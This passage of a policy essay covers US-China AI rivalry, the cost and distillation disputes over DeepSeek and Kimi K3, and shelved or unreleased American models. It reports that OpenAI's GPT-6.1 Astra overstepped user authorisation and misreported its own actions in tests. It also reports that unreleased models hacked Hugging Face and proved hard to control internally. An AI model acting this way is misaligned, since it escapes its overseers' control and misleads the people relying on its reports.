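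Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. They can then give the government access for up to thirty days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order specifies that this is not a compulsory licence. Just Security points out that the order does not state what the thirty days are for, though press reports suggest that they give officials time to find and fix weaknesses.

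Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and does not restrict open ones after release. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not establish which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops companies sharing models with other governments. A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, had sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

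Some critics doubt that companies can really refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "'voluntary' in name only". Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode a chaotic ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Companies that saw this happen to a competitor have a strong reason to cooperate.

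The framework could help the American government learn a good deal about the hacking abilities of American models, but it does little to close the information gap between rivals. Competitors do not see the results, and foreign governments cannot judge the tests because their contents are classified. The thirty days are counted back from a planned release, so a company that meant to keep a model for its own use would have no date to count from, and the order does not require it to disclose the model. The framework does not cover Chinese developers.

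Britain has proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek the compact, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026).

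Disclosure and independent checks are the parts of the compact that could show rivals something about each other, particularly since the G20 includes both the United States and China. But it is still a proposal. If each company hired its own auditors for the independent checks, a rival government would have little reason to believe them. Inspectors with access to logs and chip registries would be far more convincing, but much harder for either Washington or Beijing to accept.

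## DeepSeek and Moonshot: judging Chinese AI from outside

Twice in eighteen months, a Chinese company released an AI model that few Americans had expected so soon. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both companies published the weights, so anyone with enough chips could run and test the models, and within a few weeks outsiders had a fair idea of what each could do. They found it much harder to learn what the models had cost, how the companies had made them, and whether the Chinese government wanted the same thing from AI as the Americans did.

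### The six-million-dollar model

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. It released a model called V3 in December 2024, and its engineers described the training in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). They had used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. The final run took 2.788 million chip-hours, which the engineers priced as if they had rented the chips at $2 an hour:

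2,788,000 × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

The number of chip-hours is believable. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights to process each token, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight for each token, that makes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Pre-training took 2.664 million of the chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, roughly a sixth of its top speed. The chips could easily have done the work in the time DeepSeek reported.

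The engineers stated that the $5.6 million excluded their earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. At roughly $30,000 per H800, buying 2,048 of them would have cost $61 million, eleven times the famous figure.

Few people outside the industry noticed V3. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training V3 to reason at length before answering. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests, and DeepSeek offered it in a free app. Many commentators then compared the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American companies. In *On Kimi K3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz likens this to comparing what DeepSeek spent on apples with what OpenAI spent on food. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent and the company lost nearly $600 billion in value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered until then.

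DeepSeek had not hidden the limits of its figure, but it did not publish its total budget, so outsiders could not make the right comparison. The cost of turning V3 into R1 became public only in September 2025, when DeepSeek's researchers reported in *Nature* that the work had cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. They also acknowledged using some older Nvidia A100s for preparatory work.

The number of chips DeepSeek owned is still disputed. Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that it had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of the export controls. SemiAnalysis (2025), a firm that studies the chip industry, also estimated about 50,000 chips in *DeepSeek Debates*, but as a mixture of H100s, H800s and H20s. An H20 has less than a third of the computing power of an H100, so this estimate implied far less total computing power than Wang's.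 SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the price of the V3 training run. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had used legally bought H800s.

Outsiders who looked closely were roughly right about R1's abilities and the narrow cost of training V3, but they had to guess at the rest of DeepSeek's spending. Investors seem to have made the larger mistake in interpreting a published number.

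### Spending plans after the crash

The biggest American companies went ahead with their data centres, though they would have had good reason to cancel some if they had believed that a good model really cost $6 million. Meta had announced on 24 January that it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025, and in April it raised this to $64–72 billion. Microsoft kept to its plan of about $80 billion for the financial year ending in June. Alphabet, Google's parent, announced on 4 February that it would spend about $75 billion, up from $53 billion in 2024, and two days later Amazon indicated that it would spend about $100 billion, up from $83 billion.

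These companies had already ordered much of the equipment, and they had an argument for buying the rest. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, pointed to the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that total consumption rises. On this view, cheap AI meant more demand for chips. Nadella had an interest in saying so, but the argument was sound enough that a falling share price could not settle the matter.

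R1 affected the timing of releases more than the budgets. On the day of the crash Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, welcomed the competition and wrote that the company would "pull up some releases". Mowshowitz thinks R1 forced American developers to release several models and features sooner, and to show users the model's written reasoning, as DeepSeek's app did. This counts as racing, but OpenAI hurried because it had seen a rival's finished product, and would have had less reason to hurry if DeepSeek had not released R1.

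China's leaders may not have known how good their companies were. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), R1 seems to have surprised them, and it made them more confident.

### What Moonshot claimed for Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), was less dramatic than the headlines. It concedes that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice a gap, but claims that K3 consistently beat the other models Moonshot tested. The company's own results mostly support this, though Claude Opus 4.8 scored 49.8 to K3's 43.5 on one set of very hard academic questions.

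Moonshot did not say in the announcement how much K3 cost to train or how many chips the training used. It reported only that design changes and better training methods had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability.

The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). Axios relied heavily on rankings by Arena, a company that has people compare models' answers. Arena ranked K3 first for building websites and similar work, ahead of the two American models that Moonshot admitted were better. K3 also cost 40 per cent less than Opus 4.8.

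A week later, the British and American government institutes that test AI published a less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked them to build attacks. The strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it six and seven times.

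The two institutes tested only hacking, and K3 may be unusually weak at it. Mowshowitz relays a possible explanation, which is that if Moonshot trained K3 partly on Fable's answers, and Fable refuses to help with hacking, K3 would have had little hacking material to learn from. So the tests support the claim that K3 was behind, but they are a poor guide to how far behind it was at writing software or answering scientific questions.

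### Counting the months

American commentators usually measure China's lag in AI in months. They find the American model that the best Chinese model matches and count the time between the two releases. For example, the American institute CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model was about as good overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so the gap was six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so the gap was four months.

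| Who made the estimate | What it compares | China's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, before K3 | Chinese and American models since 2023, all abilities | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4, all abilities | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all abilities | about 6 months |
| UK AISI, before testing K3 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4, hacking | 4–7 months |
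| Nathan Lambert, July 2026 | Kimi K3, all abilities | 3–5 months |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3, all abilities | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Chris McGuire, July 2026 | China's general position | 6–8 months |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the second figure. The fourth comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by UK AISI, whose testers had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, wrote at Interconnects. McGuire gave his range in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026).

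Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the US lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow that he didn't think "anybody truly knows what's going on". Fedasiuk later published a paper titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

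Estimates of the gap between Chinese and American AI differ partly because of when they are made. If a new Chinese model matches the best American model of four months earlier, and no better Chinese model comes out for another three months, the measured gap grows to seven months even if Chinese engineers are working as fast as ever. When the next model appears, the gap drops back to four and newspapers report that China is catching up. Anyone who measures on the day of a Chinese release will therefore get a smaller number than someone who averages over the year. American releases have the opposite effect. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July but ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), because American companies had released stronger models in between.

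Results also depend on the choice of test. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at programming. But on CAISI's own unpublished programming tasks, which no developer could have trained on, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. It scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on those tasks, compared with 12 points below on a well-known public set. Public test results, which are what most people see on launch day, probably overstate the abilities of new models in general.

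After these corrections, K3 was most likely four to six months behind the best American models that people could buy. A forecaster would have predicted roughly that gap. Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index that fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. The surprise in July 2026 therefore came mostly from people's expectations, some of which had overestimated the American lead. Axios reports that American officials had been reassured by estimates of six to twelve months.

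These figures all compare released models, so they cannot show how far ahead the Americans' unreleased models were, or whether Chinese companies had better models they had not released.

### How much did Chinese companies copy?

In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a good model and trains its own model on the answers. American companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, but their terms of service forbid competitors from distilling their models.

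The accusations against Chinese companies go back to 2024, when Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed to be connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. After R1 came out, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published their own accounts in February 2026, and the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April.

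On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They thought the Chinese government probably knew, Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. Their strongest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, was that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

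China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the accusations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. The spokesperson added that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the claims "unfounded accusations and smears". The commerce ministry did not specifically deny that Chinese companies had trained on American models' answers, but complained that the United States had "smeared common practices as aggressive acts".

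Americans disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The three agencies say distillation is central to the companies' strategy, and McGuire notes that K3 often introduces itself as Claude and that its word choice resembles Fable's. Lambert thinks distillation contributed only a little to K3 and that Moonshot's engineers solved the same problems as their American counterparts.

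The dates don't fit the stronger form of the accusation well. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, but because of the government's temporary ban it had been on sale for only about eighteen days when K3 appeared. Moonshot could have used Fable to polish K3 in that time, but could hardly have pre-trained a model of that size with it. For most of K3's development, Moonshot would have had only older American models to copy. Text written by Claude is also common on the internet, so a model might pick up some of Claude's habits without any deliberate campaign to copy it.

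The volume of copied text doesn't settle the question either. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens copied since 2024, and even ten billion is less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained V3. But post-training uses far less text, and a small amount of very good text can matter a lot there. This fits Mowshowitz's view that K3's pre-training was further behind the Americans than its post-training, and that distillation was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story".

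Moonshot's chips are also in dispute. The White House stated that the company trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Lambert has also heard that Chinese companies get around the export controls, but he points out that outsiders have very few measurements. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it could not serve them all, which suggests that it was short of chips.

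A company that depends on copying the leader can stay close behind but will struggle to overtake, and it would probably slow down if the leader did. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued in April that abilities gained this way might not last as defences improved, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An American who believes that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy should therefore worry less about losing the lead than someone who accepts Lambert's account. Officials have used the accusation of distillation mainly to argue for tougher measures against China, which might make sense on either account.

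### What Beijing wants

In November 2024, two months before DeepSeek released R1, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commission defined AGI as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. The word "racing" implied a competitor, and commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

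The commission's case rested on China's general drive to lead in AI. In 2017 the government had announced a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI by 2030, and it had supported the industry generously. Other official documents come closer to naming AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the following month the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it. English translations often give the phrase as "artificial general intelligence", but it can equally mean "general-purpose AI", which describes any chatbot.

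The journalist Garrison Lovely called the commission's evidence "threadbare" in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024). The commission had not shown that China had a crash programme to build a machine that outthinks everyone, and a government can want to lead the world in AI without one. Lovely's title also suggests that an American Manhattan Project might prompt Beijing to start its own.

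Specialists on Chinese policy mostly side with the critics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he describes Chinese leaders as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices, much as they earlier wanted the internet there. RAND's Karson Elmgren likewise sees a government interested in economic growth and industrial upgrading (The Week, *Is China winning the AI race?*).

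Chan's article, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, says that Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and physical machines, but it names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, as exceptions who do talk about AGI. These exceptions matter because the two men run two of the country's leading developers. American Affairs finds that some Chinese researchers, especially at start-ups that build models, share the American belief in AGI. Lambert, who has visited several Chinese companies, thinks that most of them want to build the best intelligence they can, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and that they published their weights mainly to win users and attention.

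The Chinese government's actions are better evidence of its intentions than its words. If Chinese leaders had been directing a race to AGI, DeepSeek's success should not have surprised them. According to Interconnects, Xi Jinping publicly committed China to open-source AI in the week K3 came out. A state that expected a decisive advantage from building AGI first would probably not let its companies give away their best models. But the policy might suit China only while it is behind, and Beijing could quickly reverse it if a Chinese company took the lead.

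The commission was probably wrong about the Chinese government in November 2024, and closer to right about some Chinese companies. But an estimate of a rival's intentions can go out of date, as American doubts about Soviet plans in 1963 did when Khrushchev signed his decree the next year. R1's success in January 2025, and later K3, gave Chinese leaders reasons to reconsider what was possible.

David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, told the Brookings podcast that fear of China does not drive most American policy, though it makes some of it easier to defend after the fact. He also thinks the idea of a race is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy. This would be hard to reconcile with Chan's view unless China is racing to use AI rather than to invent AGI, which is more or less what both men believe.

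### After Kimi K3

Investors took K3 more calmly than R1. Nvidia's shares fell by a little over 2 per cent on the day, compared with 17 per cent in January 2025, while Google's fell 4.4 per cent. Doubts about heavy American spending returned, but analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising (Liu, 2026, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*). OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when K3 came out, so those models aren't evidence that it hurried either company.

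The quickest response to K3 may have come from another Chinese company, Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed. The weekend after K3's release, it announced that it would publish the weights of a new model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Xi's speech may have influenced that decision as much as Moonshot did.

People in Washington used K3 to support opposite policies. Fortune wrote that it might lead the government to relax its controls on American models, so that American companies could stay ahead, or encourage those who wanted to cripple Chinese AI. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an open letter urging the government not to restrict open models prematurely, arguing that this would leave the field to China. Mowshowitz complains that several times since R1, claims that China has caught up have convinced many people in Washington and substantially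 affected policy.

Several of the proposed restrictions were older than K3. According to an Axios report that Lambert quotes, officials had considered blacklisting Chinese AI companies in 2025, and the National Security Agency had considered warning American businesses about them. The agency did not join in naming six of the Chinese companies until September 2026, eight weeks after K3's release. K3 may have helped get that warning published, but the suspicion of distillation was two years old by then.

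## Unreleased and shelved models at American AI companies

The estimates of China's lag all compare models that anyone can buy or download. OpenAI and Anthropic both have stronger models that they have not released. Each has to guess how good the other's are, and photographs of data centres would not help much. But the two companies are based in the same city, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and release new models every few weeks or months. Most of their secrets that have come out did so within months, whereas the Soviet Union hid its Moon landing programme for 25 years.

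### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to put on general sale. Instead it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic (2026) listed Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business among the programme's partners. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, wrote that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

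Competitors learned a good deal from this because Anthropic published test results along with the warning. Google, which also builds frontier models, was a partner and could presumably try Mythos. In June, Epoch AI judged from the public evidence that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its advantage at finding them was less clear. Anthropic did not reveal how it had trained the model.

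OpenAI's Sam Altman dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing". Shortly afterwards OpenAI expanded its own programme for giving trusted security specialists access to its models' hacking abilities. That programme had been running since February, and OpenAI would have needed to expand it anyway as its models improved. Ding notes that the public record is not enough to determine whether OpenAI was copying Anthropic.

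According to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026), leaked materials had hinted at the model two weeks before the 7 April announcement. OpenAI may therefore have known about Mythos by late March, and comparing the company's behaviour before and after 7 April could miss its first reaction. An internal record of OpenAI bringing forward a training run or a release because of Mythos would be better evidence, but no such record is public.

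OpenAI slowed down that summer, at least briefly. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also paused some training for two weeks after unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *path to astra* says the company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted a big one on 28 August.

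Anthropic meanwhile insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to go public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep up. It slowed down anyway, without knowing what Anthropic had in reserve. The delay was short, and GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI's warning.

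### How far ahead the unreleased models are

In November, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff were arguing about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to keep training new ones.

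The companies' mathematical results support the employees who called the unreleased models "far more powerful." That phrase is imprecise, and some of these employees feared that their executives would put profits before safety, so a frightening description would have helped their case. But an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Other mathematicians can check a proof without having the model, so publishing one is a convincing way to show what a hidden model can do.

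OpenAI revealed a hidden model in the same way. On 8 September, five days after it launched GPT-6 Astra, it announced that an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" had solved another famous problem. A competitor that had bought access to Astra to gauge OpenAI's progress would have been testing OpenAI's second-best model.

The most careful outside study of a company's hidden progress came from METR, which spent eleven weeks between August and October studying Anthropic. It examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for some 80 per cent of the speed-up. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), the estimated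 pace is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the researchers analyse the tests, and drops to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models.

The change of pace matters to anyone trying to correct for the delay between a model's training and its release. Suppose that a competitor's information about Anthropic is three months old. At the old pace, the competitor should add three months of progress to its estimate. At twice the pace it should add

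3 × 2 = 6

months of progress at the old rate, and with METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 the right correction is anywhere from 3.3 to 8.7 months. A competitor that did not know Anthropic had sped up would underestimate it.

The speed-up was hard to see from outside. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could have concluded that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise not changed, but the unreleased models rule that out. He was surprised that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These well-informed outsiders underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving, whereas American analysts in 1960 had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles.

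OpenAI may have guessed better than the CIA's analysts did. Its researchers were using similar models for similar work and could judge from experience how much the models helped. The CIA's analysts went wrong by assuming that Soviet engineers worked like NASA's, but OpenAI and Anthropic are alike.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made these cuts and which findings depended on the removed evidence. It found some of the cuts difficult to describe without revealing the confidential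 information.

A competitor might want such a report for technical detail that would help it build better models, and for news of how fast Anthropic is moving, which might persuade it to hurry. The cuts seem to have protected the technical detail, but METR published its main conclusion about Anthropic's speed, so the cuts would not have stopped that conclusion from making OpenAI or Google rush.

Anthropic had been a little more reserved in August, when it published a report on the risks of its models that described AI as a big help that had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic's staff thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.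 *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

AI that speeds up research is one of the dangers Anthropic has promised to watch for. METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

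METR's study is a real but partial example of the early disclosure that Fudenberg and Koh suggest. It took nearly three months and covered one company, and competitors have to trust METR for much of it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and other failures

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the release. OpenAI confirmed this later that day, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

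Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorised and one of whether it reported honestly what it had done. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) praises the decision to cancel the launch but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

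The N1 could not do its job, whereas OpenAI worried about what GPT-6.1 Astra might do without permission. If Anthropic had heard only that OpenAI had cancelled a model, it might have concluded that OpenAI was in trouble, when OpenAI had a capable model that it could not safely sell. The cancellation gave competitors reason to worry a little less about losing customers, but not about who would build the most powerful AI.

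The newspaper report revealed the planned October release and its cancellation together, so competitors had little time to be misled by the hidden cancellation into hurrying to match a release that was never coming. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Other models have disappointed their developers. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 three months later. In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion weights, while it was still training. Within six weeks The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its release because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

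In June 2024 Anthropic promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus later that year, but it never did. Some people assumed that the training had failed. SemiAnalysis reported that it had gone well and that Anthropic was using the model privately to improve a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In January 2025 Dario Amodei denied that a larger model had played any part in training Sonnet, which left what happened to Opus unexplained.

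These cases give only weak support to the idea that hidden failures make AI companies overrate one another, as the N1's hidden failures led American analysts to overrate the Soviet program. The problems with Orion and Behemoth became public before the models did. Nobody has shown that a competitor spent more or moved faster because it didn't know a rival's run had failed. Developers also know from their own failed runs that competitors must have some too.

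A leaked failure can even make a company look weaker than it is, giving rivals a false reason to relax. The reports about Orion led to talk that AI progress was slowing. Then in December 2024 OpenAI showed o3, a different model trained to reason at length, which did far better on several hard tests than any model then on sale.

### A rumour about Navier–Stokes

In September 2026 OpenAI hurried because of something it heard about a rival, and it later published an account of what it did. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about ninety years whether a smooth flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems.

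According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. This was probably the large run it had paused, which it restarted that day. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set the partly trained model to work on all the open ones and some easier problems.

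OpenAI ran many copies of the model, or agents, that could message each other. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Because of that success, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. A group of about 10,000 agents found the solution on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. They proved that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

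OpenAI then contacted the two people behind the rumour, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Believing that they had also solved Navier–Stokes, it offered to announce the results together and recognise that they had been first. They had actually solved a version of the Euler problem. OpenAI was the first to solve Navier–Stokes, after spending five days trying to catch up with a solution that did not exist.

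Buckmaster, however, told Scientific American that OpenAI apparently already had a team on the problem, and alleged that it turned to the versions with an outside force after hearing about his and Alpöge's work. OpenAI says that it started the effort because of the rumour and assigned agents to every version from the start. In both accounts, OpenAI changed what it was doing within days of hearing about a competitor.

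Apart from the rumour, information may also have reached OpenAI through its programming tool, Codex, which Alpöge and Buckmaster had used in their work. OpenAI said that none of its researchers or agents had seen the pair's results before they were public. It could not completely rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," Buckmaster said in a statement quoted by the Californian television station KION. The similarity could also be innocent, since Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

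The race was cheap by the standards of AI companies. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems, which Willison calculated would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The Navier–Stokes work took 130 billion of them, or about $6.5 million.

OpenAI would probably have tried these problems without the rumour, since its other stated reason for starting was that its new model was already doing unusually well in mathematics. The rumour most likely affected mainly when OpenAI started. OpenAI says it kept all its usual safeguards, and nothing public contradicts this. Still, the researchers began running large numbers of agents on a model that had been in training for only four days. A week later, OpenAI said it was now focusing on understanding the model.

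### How the secrets came out

| What a company had not made public | How outsiders learned of it | How long it stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Leaked materials, then Anthropic's announcement | Two weeks from leak to announcement; longer in all |
| OpenAI's model for Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's announcement of the proof | 11 days after training began |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's poor results on safety tests | A newspaper report | Unknown, probably weeks |
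| Anthropic's private estimate of its speed-up | METR's review | About three months |

The table covers only secrets that have come out, so it makes hiding things look harder than it is. But it does show how many ways information can leak. The most important is through employees. Soviet engineers who talked to a foreign reporter about the N1 would have risked prison, whereas people at OpenAI and Anthropic risk their jobs and can usually find another. California also doesn't let employers ban staff from joining a competitor. Engineers who move cannot take documents, but they will remember which experiments failed.

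Frequent releases make failures hard to hide for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two smaller models in September and planned the next for October. If a company that releases models this often stops making progress, its customers will notice within months.

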